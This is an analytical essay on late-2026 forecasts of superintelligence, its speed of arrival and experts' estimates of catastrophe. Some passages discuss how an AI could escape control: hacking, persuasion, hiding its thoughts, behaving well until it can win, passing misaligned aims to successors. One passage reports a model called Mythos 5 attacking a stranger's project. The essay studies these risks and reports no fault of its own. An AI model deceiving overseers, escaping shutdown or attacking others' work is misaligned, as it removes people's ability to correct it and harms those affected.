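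The question is urgent if there is a real chance that superintelligence will arrive before the safety work is finished, and if mistakes would be irreversible. If the safety work takes thirty years, an arrival in 2050 would count as soon. People usually expect irreversible mistakes because they expect a fast takeoff and a decisive advantage, but the argument doesn't depend on either.

### The forecasts of late 2026

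Several forecasters brought their dates forward in November 2026. The sharpest change came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) gave new forecasts for two milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" is roughly one so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks, which comes close to superintelligence.

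Three days later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that he had changed his mind. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) that Sentinel, another forecasting group, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of these changes but worried that some people were overreacting. The researcher Ege Erdil still expected a longer wait in a debate Patel published, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord also expected a longer wait, but he gave his dates in July, before most of the year's news.

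| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Patel | 13 November | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
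| Sentinel | November | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | 18 November | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Erdil | 27 November | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Ord | July | AI that could take over the world and at least doubles the speed of science | Median 2038 |

The disagreement is smaller than the dates suggest. AI could replace AI researchers years before machines do every job, so someone could accept both 2027 for the first and 2040 for the second. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Ord's 80% range ran from about three years to more than a hundred.

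### The speedup at Anthropic

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast mainly because of one investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR estimated the combined test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, or about 29 points a year instead of 15.

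METR also guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would be making progress roughly 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. The most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model of AI progress gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by November. In the simulated futures where that happened, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028.

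The 1.9 estimate is less certain than METR's statistical range of 1.5 to 2.8 suggests. Other assumptions about how hard the test questions were gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean almost no speedup. METR concluded that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the speedup, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) offers a rival explanation in a late addition to a running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering, and nobody credited AI assistants with that. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later, so it may just have been slower to get the same benefit. In that case its models would keep improving at the new pace rather than accelerating further. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities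 accelerated* gives this some support. Progress sped up on three measures of capability around the arrival of reasoning models, but not on a fourth, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Companies haven't focused their reinforcement learning on working under such limits.

The forecasters' own record is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expects the fastest progress, moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. That forecast moved by more than a year in three months, and it could also move back. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) hardly changed their forecasts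 in August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

On 22 November OpenAI published figures that companies usually keep private. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), reported how well the company's models predict unseen text after pretraining. The measure, called loss, is the quantity that pretraining lowers. It is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability a model gave to the text that actually came next. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual, the typical value of *p* rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

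*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits a line with one bend to the loss figures, which cover 13 models and text from OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from then on, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.7. Falling from 0.76 to 0.7 would take nearly three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

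In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation for the bend, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of saved-up research all at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise notes that GPT-5.2 did little better on this measure than GPT-4, which is almost three years older. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, or roughly 0.06 a year. If OpenAI was catching up, that average is a better guide to the future than the steep part of the curve, and the next step would take about a year. Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes partly from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that the test text was small.

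Loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Jared Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's curve in reply, calls loss an excellent research tool but says it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit on AI. Two capability indexes for finished models show no bend to match OpenAI's, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's researchers hypothesize that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. OpenAI's pretraining clearly improved in 2026, but the sevenfold figure is still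 a poor basis for predicting when superintelligence will arrive.

### What AIs can do, and how reliably

Patel cited progress in mathematics as a major reason for changing his mind. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed two months later. Patel expects similar progress in AI research, and Pachocki thinks a similarly rapid series of advances in pretraining is conceivable as early as 2027.

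But computers can check mathematical answers, so a model can practise on a problem thousands of times. Ord points out that an AI learning to run a profitable café this way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. AI research is in between. A computer can tell whether a new training method lowers the loss, but each test may take days and many chips, so a good researcher has to choose which experiments are worth running.

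In July Ord counted that choice among the abilities AIs hadn't demonstrated, but by October there was evidence that they had. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem by 24 recruited experts, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Eight problems are a small sample of research work, and Ord's list also includes noticing which conceptual problems matter and inventing new architectures. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR report, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

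The best evidence for a longer wait is that AI models are still unreliable on easy questions. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) collected 544 questions that people find easy, starting from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but only 86% on average when they had to be right repeatedly and on close variants of the same question. Most of the mistakes were in visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than it did on text. They argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst.

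Unreliability matters most in long projects. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time and never notices its mistakes has only a 22% chance of completing fifty steps correctly (0.97^50). Real agents, however, notice many of their mistakes, and researchers can leave the steps that need good visual perception to people. Unreliability is therefore a better reason to doubt that AI will soon do every job than to doubt that it will soon do most AI research.

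### Hanson and Yudkowsky on takeoff

In 2016, Caplan rejected the claim of rapid progress and said that Hanson had won his debate with Yudkowsky about it. Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. Yudkowsky thought a single project might build an AI that could redesign itself, with each improvement helping it find the next. It could then go from below human level to far above it in weeks or less, before the rest of the world could respond. His favourite comparison was between humans and chimpanzees, whose brains are built much like ours. He thought a few differences in design had been enough to let humans reach the moon.

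Hanson thought culture explained more of that difference, because humans can pass on what they learn and build on one another's work. In his view, progress comes from many small innovations in different places, and anyone who wants to use them has to trade. A lone project would therefore have to improve faster than the whole economy that supplied it. He still thought change could be fast, but without one AI pulling far ahead of the rest. In an article the same year, he suggested that after the next great transition the world economy might take between a week and a month to double.

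Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether intelligence depends mainly on a few deep insights into design or, as Hanson thought, on a large stock of knowledge. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested something close to this by training small models on every combination of public designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better text multiplied the efficiency of training by 12, and better designs by only 3.7. The models were tiny by current standards, but Hanson looks right on this point. He also looks right that AI would come from large organisations with close rivals rather than from a small team in a basement. Yudkowsky was closer to right about generality, since one fairly simple training method produced models that can write poems and prove theorems, without anyone assembling them from thousands of special tools.

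Self-improvement is now under way in a form neither of them described. Thousands of researchers work alongside AIs that write most of the code and run the simpler experiments. Ord thinks this is somewhat safer than a program that rewrites itself overnight, because people can watch what happens and correct it. It is unclear whether the process will stay gradual.

### Does self-improvement speed up or run out?

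Suppose AIs do all the research, and each time their capability doubles, so does the amount of research they get done in a month. Research also gets harder, so each doubling takes *k* times as much work as the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, the one after *n* more doublings takes:

*T* × (*k*/2)^*n*

With *T* at 12 and *k* at 1.5, the doublings take 12 months, then 9, then a little under 7, and so on. However many doublings there were before the AIs reached some physical limit, they would all fit into 48 months. With *k* at 3, the doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, so progress slows even though the researchers keep getting better. An intelligence explosion needs *k* to be less than 2.

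In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find. His best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Sustaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But the number of components doubled about twenty times over that period, so each doubling took only about 15% more work than the last. In the formula, *k* would be about 1.15, well below 2, so the example does not rule out an explosion.

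Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is stronger. If AIs did nine tenths of the work instantly and the last tenth took as long as ever, research would go only ten times as fast. Better chips didn't double engineers' research output, and smarter AIs may not double it either if they spend their time waiting for experiments to finish. He also argues that a claim as extraordinary as an intelligence explosion needs very strong evidence, which its supporters haven't provided.

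Tom Davidson, who studies this feedback loop at the research organisation Forethought, thinks METR's investigation of Anthropic weakens the objection without removing it. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) he says that extra research labour has already made progress about twice as fast without running short of computing power, which rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks. Shortages could still appear later. He moved a long way towards expecting AI to take over AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting an explosion afterwards. (Anyone who accepts nostalgebraist's explanation of the speedup should move less on both.)

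Progress might also slow because some improvements help much only in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the made-up example of a technique that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. AIs limited to today's computers would not benefit from techniques that need bigger ones. Davidson guesses that the effect is small, based on how companies probably measure their progress, and asks them to publish the data that would show whether it is.

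Nobody has good grounds for much confidence about how soon or how suddenly superintelligence might come. In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says he doesn't know whether progress would fizzle out or "go vertical" when there is far more talent than computing power. He gives a 25% chance that it takes less than a year to get from AI that can do 90% of knowledge work to AI that is smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, and a 25% chance that it takes more than ten years.

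### What happens to a one-year lead

Ord says that when progress is steady, a company that starts a year behind stays about a year behind. If the leader's AIs speed up its research, the same one-year lead can represent much more progress. For example, if the leader makes five years' worth of ordinary progress in one year while its rival makes one, the gap between them grows from one year's progress to five.

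The rival is only a year behind on the calendar, and may get the same speedup when it reaches the same point. So the leader has a decisive advantage only if it can use that year to stop others from catching up. A company with much better AI researchers doesn't automatically have better weapons or more factories. Ord compares a new superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate who lacks the experience to run Apple, and thinks gaining such experience might take from six months to twenty years, depending on the job. Breaking into computers and persuading people would take less preparation, and Alexander thinks superhuman persuasion is the easiest way for an AI to become unstoppable.

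Leads in AI have been short so far. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI pulled ahead after its speedup in 2024, and Anthropic caught up after its own. Theft could make leads even shorter. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher trained in the near future, and perhaps the finished model. That would make it harder for one group to dominate everyone, but it would also put more people in charge of dangerous AIs and make each of them more afraid of falling behind.

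### How many attempts will there be?

Garriga-Alonso thinks present alignment methods will probably be enough, and he expects developers to get many attempts at aligning AI. He argues that AI has improved smoothly and large improvements are expensive, so no one is likely to jump from a harmless model to an unstoppable one. Failures should show up while the models are still weak enough to correct. Leike similarly argues that each model companies release is only somewhat more capable than the last, so developers can see what goes wrong in use and do better next time.

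Mythos 5 is a fair example of developers not having to get it right the first time. After the model attacked a stranger's project, Anthropic added the kind of test it had been missing, and later Claude models did much better in simulations.

But the argument from cost has become weaker. If METR is right that computing power doesn't explain Anthropic's speedup, better methods are now producing gains that used to require spending more on computing. The public also learns little from gradual releases about the models that companies keep for themselves, which would be the first to help design their successors. Ord adds that if one of those models were misaligned, it could pass its aims on to its successor.

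Faster progress also leaves developers fewer attempts to make AI safe. Suppose AI would take five years to go from harmless to unstoppable at the old pace, and a company trains a new model every three months, which gives it twenty tries. If the same progress takes one year, the company gets four tries. Each model is a much bigger step than before, and the company has no more time than before to study what went wrong. Alexander gives only even odds that, before the point of no return, an AI disaster or near-disaster will frighten people as much as the attacks of September 2001 did.

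Even if developers get twenty tries, some AI has to be the first one capable of taking over. Yudkowsky worries that an AI may behave well until then because it can't yet win. Garriga-Alonso and Leike are right that developers get to practise, but they can't practise on the case that matters most, as Yudkowsky says. The practice is more useful the more the last model they can correct resembles the first one they can't. The two models are more alike when takeoff is slow, which is the best reason to care about its speed.

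### The 2016 exchange, ten years later

In March 2016 Caplan saw no reason to find rapid progress plausible. He wrote that he would "be grateful if we have self-driving cars" before his younger son was old enough to drive, ten years later. This was a hope rather than a forecast, and it roughly came true. By March 2026 people in several American cities could hail a car with nobody at the wheel. In November Waymo was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), though it had stopped using freeways after some of its cars drove into a construction closure. Nobody can yet buy a car that can drive itself everywhere.

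The achievement he treated as a generous hope for the decade turned out to be one of its smaller ones. In the same ten years, AI went from winning at Go to proving the Riemann hypothesis. This counts against his sense of what was plausible, but it doesn't refute his view of takeoff, because none of it happened in weeks and no AI has left its rivals far behind.

Yudkowsky gave no year, but he said he would be "pretty shocked" if life as we know it were still going on two years after an AI passed a "no-holds-barred Turing Test over all human capabilities" that a one-hour conversation can test. He said he would also be pretty shocked if any AI passed such a test before the end of the world.

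Yudkowsky hasn't been proved wrong on those terms. Jones and Bergen found in 2025 that people who chatted for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to act human. But five minutes with an ordinary judge is a much easier test than an hour with someone determined to find any human ability the machine lacks. Today's models would probably fail the harder test because they still make mistakes on questions people find easy. Yudkowsky also said that an AI would need to be strictly superhuman to pass as human. That remark fits today's models well, since they are superhuman at some things and worse than a child at others.

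His conditions are also hard to prove wrong, because he would not be shocked if no AI passed the test until it was strong enough to end the world. The other half of his comment is easier to check. When he tried to infer a forecast from his own plans, he found he seemed to be planning for 8 to 40 years, or 2024 to 2056. That range covers every median date in the table above. He also warned that when a breakthrough makes a technology look five years off, it is really between 2 and 20 years off. Applied in late 2026, that rule would put superintelligence between 2028 and 2046.

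## How likely experts think catastrophe is

We will eventually be able to check predictions of when superintelligence arrives, but we may never find out who was right about the danger. Estimates of the danger are also hard to compare, because people often quote a p(doom), or "probability of doom", without saying what counts as doom, by when, or how hard they expect people to try to prevent it.

Two people who agree about the risks can still give different numbers if they define catastrophe differently. If both think there is a 40% chance of AIs taking over, and both accept Greenblatt's guess that a takeover would have a 25% chance of ending in extinction, one can say 40%, meaning loss of control, and the other 10%, meaning extinction. Estimates also depend on the period they cover. A steady 1% risk each year comes to about 10% over the next decade and about 52% by 2100.

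### Five estimates and their wording

Irving published his estimate in TIME in October 2026. Tom's Hardware had reported Hubinger's a month earlier in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Transformer gives estimates for Greenblatt, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, and David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Deadline in the wording | Assumption about effort |
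|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving | About 50% | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | None | None, but he thinks what people do in the next 2 to 10 years will decide it |
| Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None |
| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None |
| Dalrymple | 5–8%, down from 40–50% | AI causes human extinction | None | No further progress on alignment |
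| Greenblatt | 7% | Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI | None | Countries cooperate and invest heavily in safety |

The two lowest figures are similar but apply to very different conditions. Dalrymple puts the risk at 5–8% even if alignment research makes no more progress. Greenblatt's 7% is the risk he thinks would remain if the world tried hard to prevent catastrophe, so he presumably thinks the present risk is higher. Dalrymple finds current models better aligned than he had expected, though he lowered his estimate in January 2026, six months before Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project.

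Amodei's figure covers more than AIs turning on people. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an earlier interview in which he gave a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That range combined failures of the model with failures by people, organisations and countries. Someone who gave 5% to a rogue AI and 20% to a war or dictatorship that AI made possible could agree with his estimate.

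Lists of famous people's estimates usually leave out these details. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* gives Hinton's estimate as 50%, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives it as 10–20%. Estimates in the second list range from less than 0.01% for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

Warnings that avoid numbers are also hard to interpret. In September 2026, Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). One reader might take "meaningful" to mean 2% and another 30%.

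### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the most careful attempt to show where a probability of catastrophe comes from. It splits the argument into six premises about the years up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

Others have since filled in the same list. Soares did so in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* The forecasting company Good Judgment put the premises to superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. Carlsmith published their 2023 answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

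| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AIs that make plans, understand power and beat the best humans at tasks that bring it | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% | 90% |
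| Some of them do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| That is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys most of the future's potential value | 95% | 40% | 100% |
| All six, multiplied | 5% | 0.2% | 69% |

Carlsmith's calculation is 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 0.05. He gave only 40% to the premise about alignment because he expected ordinary testing to expose many problems before release, and thought companies would have good reasons not to release an AI they doubted. He was gloomier about what would follow if alignment did prove that hard, since the least careful developers would go ahead and put pressure on the rest. A trillion dollars is about the damage of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is still a long way from everyone losing power. (Thorstad's main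 quarrel is with the premise that such AIs would seek power on this scale.)

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. He had always had little confidence in the first figure. His most and least optimistic numbers gave a range from 1% to 40%, and his best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. AI has since come much closer to satisfying the first premise. Anyone who now treats the first two premises as certain and keeps his numbers for the other four gets about 10%.

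The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did. They thought dangerous AIs were more likely to exist and to be hard to align, but they expected people to contain the damage. They gave permanent loss of power a probability of 5%, compared with his 40%, and this difference accounts for more of the gap between their overall estimates than any other. They also gave only a 40% probability that losing power would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith sees less reason to defer to forecasters on that premise because he regards it as largely a question of ethics.

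### Do long chains make everything look unlikely?

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. He gave each a 50% chance and arrived at about 2% overall. After Trump had passed four of them, the same method gave him a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

Yudkowsky used this example to describe what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than you thought, so his chances in the other two should go up. People find it hard to raise those later chances enough when they only imagine the early wins. They also avoid probabilities near 0 or 100%, and they forget that there may be other routes to the same result.

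Soares argued that Carlsmith's method of multiplying the probabilities of several steps could produce a similar estimate for any subject. Someone trying to sound reasonably unsure about each of *n* steps will put each near 50%, so the product will be near 1 in 2^*n*. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between them.

Soares also pointed out that survival can be written as a chain of conditions that must all hold. For example, it might require at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who take the problem seriously. Someone who gives these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% will conclude that humanity has a 22.5% chance of surviving. Soares made up the numbers for illustration, but his point is a good one, because whichever side has to defend every condition in a chain tends to lose the argument.

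Carlsmith answers that presenting an argument in fewer steps can hide how much it assumes. Anyone who says 50% and agrees that all six premises are necessary has to give them an average of about 89% each, which sounds much bolder than "it's a coin flip". Yudkowsky had criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether frozen bodies could be revived. Kaufman replied that he had allowed for the earlier steps and wanted more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. A commenter quoted someone from a forecasting tournament who recalled that the best forecasters used it all the time.

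Multiplying the premises' probabilities is correct if those probabilities are right, and the superforecasters' answers give some idea of how large the error can be. When they estimated all six premises together, they gave 1%, five times what their separate answers imply. Even that gap may not be a mistake, since the product of several medians needn't equal the median of everyone's products. Because 1% is still far below 69%, changing the method would remove little of the disagreement about AI between Soares and the superforecasters.

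Irving's estimate also depends on how the steps fit together. He says he isn't claiming precision, and that his 50% reflects several basic unresolved disagreements. But uncertainty alone doesn't imply 50%. With three independent open questions, each at even odds, the risk is 12.5% if all three have to go badly and 87.5% if one is enough.

### Twenty-two people who couldn't persuade each other

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a study from the spring of 2023 in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group were specialists whom the study's funder and people in the effective altruism movement had recommended. For eight weeks both groups read, made forecasts and argued. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the study,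 and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

The two groups hardly changed their estimates. The concerned group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

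The study defined catastrophe narrowly, as humanity going extinct or spending at least a million years with fewer than a million people or less than $1 trillion of yearly output. This excludes a future in which billions of healthy people live forever under AIs they can't overrule, although Carlsmith would count that future as a catastrophe. His figure and the concerned group's 20% are therefore estimates of different things.

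Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outdo human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. After working together they still disagreed about four things:

- how long it would take AI to get far beyond humans at everything that matters
- how often AIs would develop goals that could lead to extinction
- whether killing every last human would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI
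- how well society would respond to the danger

The two groups differed most strikingly over when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The concerned group's median forecast was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group began with the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

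The participants also looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and would bring their views closer together. One of the best they found was whether METR or a similar group would discover that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between their views.

The groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. So much of the gap between the concerned group's 20% and the sceptics' 0.12% came from disagreement about how soon and how badly things could go wrong.

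### What surveys of researchers found

In the newest survey of AI researchers, more than half of the respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026).

The most commonly cited probabilities still come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

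Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, was one of about 20,000 people invited to take the AI Impacts survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he read the questions and declined, objecting that many were written from the point of view of people who already believed in the danger. The organisers reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that they asked about similar outcomes in four different ways and got a median of 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. That is a decent answer to the complaint about wording, but it doesn't address the concern that people who declined may hold different views, and only about one in seven of those invited took part.

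Estimates can depend heavily on who answers. People who had chosen to attend a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the question before the event began, and their mean answer was 50.5%.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes a study that put the 2023 question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. Their answers aren't independent, because the models learned from much the same human writing, including many articles about p(doom).

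Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Superforecasters evidently don't think AI is safe but, as with Carlsmith's premises, they doubt that a serious accident would grow into the end of human control.

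### Forecasts that nobody can score

Nobody can check estimates of the chance of human extinction the way you can check a weather forecaster's, by counting how many of the days given a 30% chance of rain were wet. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved fairly soon, and Carlsmith is unsure how far their skill extends to events decades away, though he became somewhat less confident in his own view after seeing their numbers. Specialists know more about AI, but many of them chose the field because they were already worried. Carlsmith says this is true of him and most of the people he discusses the subject with.

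Even waiting until 2100 wouldn't settle much. Suppose you now think the two groups in the 2023 study are equally likely to be right, and that humanity survives the century. The sceptics gave that a probability of 99.88% and the concerned group gave it 80%. You should then put the chance that the sceptics were right at:

0.9988 / (0.9988 + 0.8) ≈ 56%

Seventy-odd years of survival would have raised your estimate from 50% to 56%. A catastrophe would be far stronger evidence for the opposite view, but there might be no survivors to revise their estimates.

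So these estimates are too imprecise to tell us whether the risk is 5% or 8%, and averaging more of them won't fix that. They are more useful for finding out what people disagree about. Carlsmith's table, for example, shows that the superforecasters mostly doubted that AI would overpower humanity, rather than that it would become powerful.

Some decisions also don't require a precise figure. One of the sceptics in the 2023 study said that a 1% chance of most people dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". Even 0.12% of eight billion people is nearly ten million. But such calculations are only as reliable as the probability used, and no track record could show whether 0.12% should have been 1% or 0.001%.

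## Whether to slow down, wait or press ahead

People have to decide what to do about superintelligence without knowing whether the risk is 1% or 50%, because companies keep building stronger models while the experts argue. Calling the question urgent is a claim about that decision. It means that people must do some things now because later will be too late. The argument runs:

1. If a superintelligence with the wrong goals takes power, nobody can undo it.
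2. Making one safe takes a lot of preparation, perhaps years.
3. The main disagreements about the danger won't end before somebody builds one.
4. So people should prepare now, without waiting to find out who is right.

Irving bases his TIME essay on the claim that the disagreements won't end in time, and he wants AI development to pause now.

The four-step argument doesn't show that AI development should pause. Someone could accept all of it, spend much more on safety research and still let the companies keep building AI. Research takes only money and people's time, so even a small chance of catastrophe justifies a lot of it. A pause would also delay whatever good the AI would have done, so it needs a stronger case.

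### Can anyone prepare for a machine that doesn't exist?

Irving thinks a failure would be irreversible, partly because an AI could kill everyone if it were good enough at hacking, persuading people, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other AIs (*Media Monitor*, 2026). Hacking would let it move between computers, so switching off the original machine wouldn't stop it. He says companies already train AIs for very similar skills.

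When only one of two choices is irreversible, there is usually a good reason to wait before making it. A government that holds off on building a superintelligence this year can still build one next year, but it can't undo building a hostile one. Waiting also involves permanent losses. People who die in the meantime can't benefit from whatever comes later, and a temporary ban might become permanent.

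Some object that early preparation is wasted, because nobody can make a machine safe before knowing how it works. This is partly true. In the 2010s, researchers worried about how to get an AI to understand human values at all, and language models later learned to do so from ordinary text.

But other early work remained useful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly asking people which of two video clips looked better. Companies later used the same method to turn language models into assistants. Some preparation also depends very little on the machine's design. Negotiating a treaty and training people to inspect AI companies both take years, whatever the treaty covers. The objection was stronger in 2016, when nobody knew what kind of AI would lead the field. Today's models may well be the direct ancestors of a superintelligence, and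 researchers can experiment on them.

Irving seems to be right that some doubts will remain when the decision is made. The best evidence on whether good behaviour carries over to a superintelligence would come from a superintelligence. But uncertainty by itself doesn't favour caution. Someone who thinks AI could soon cure cancer can also argue against waiting for every dispute to end. To argue from uncertainty to a pause, Irving has to show that a mistaken launch would be worse than a mistaken delay. Bostrom has tried to work out when that is true.

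### A 97% chance of death

Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that urgency can be a reason to hurry. About 170,000 people die every day, and a friendly superintelligence could probably cure most of what kills them, including old age. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison some critics make.

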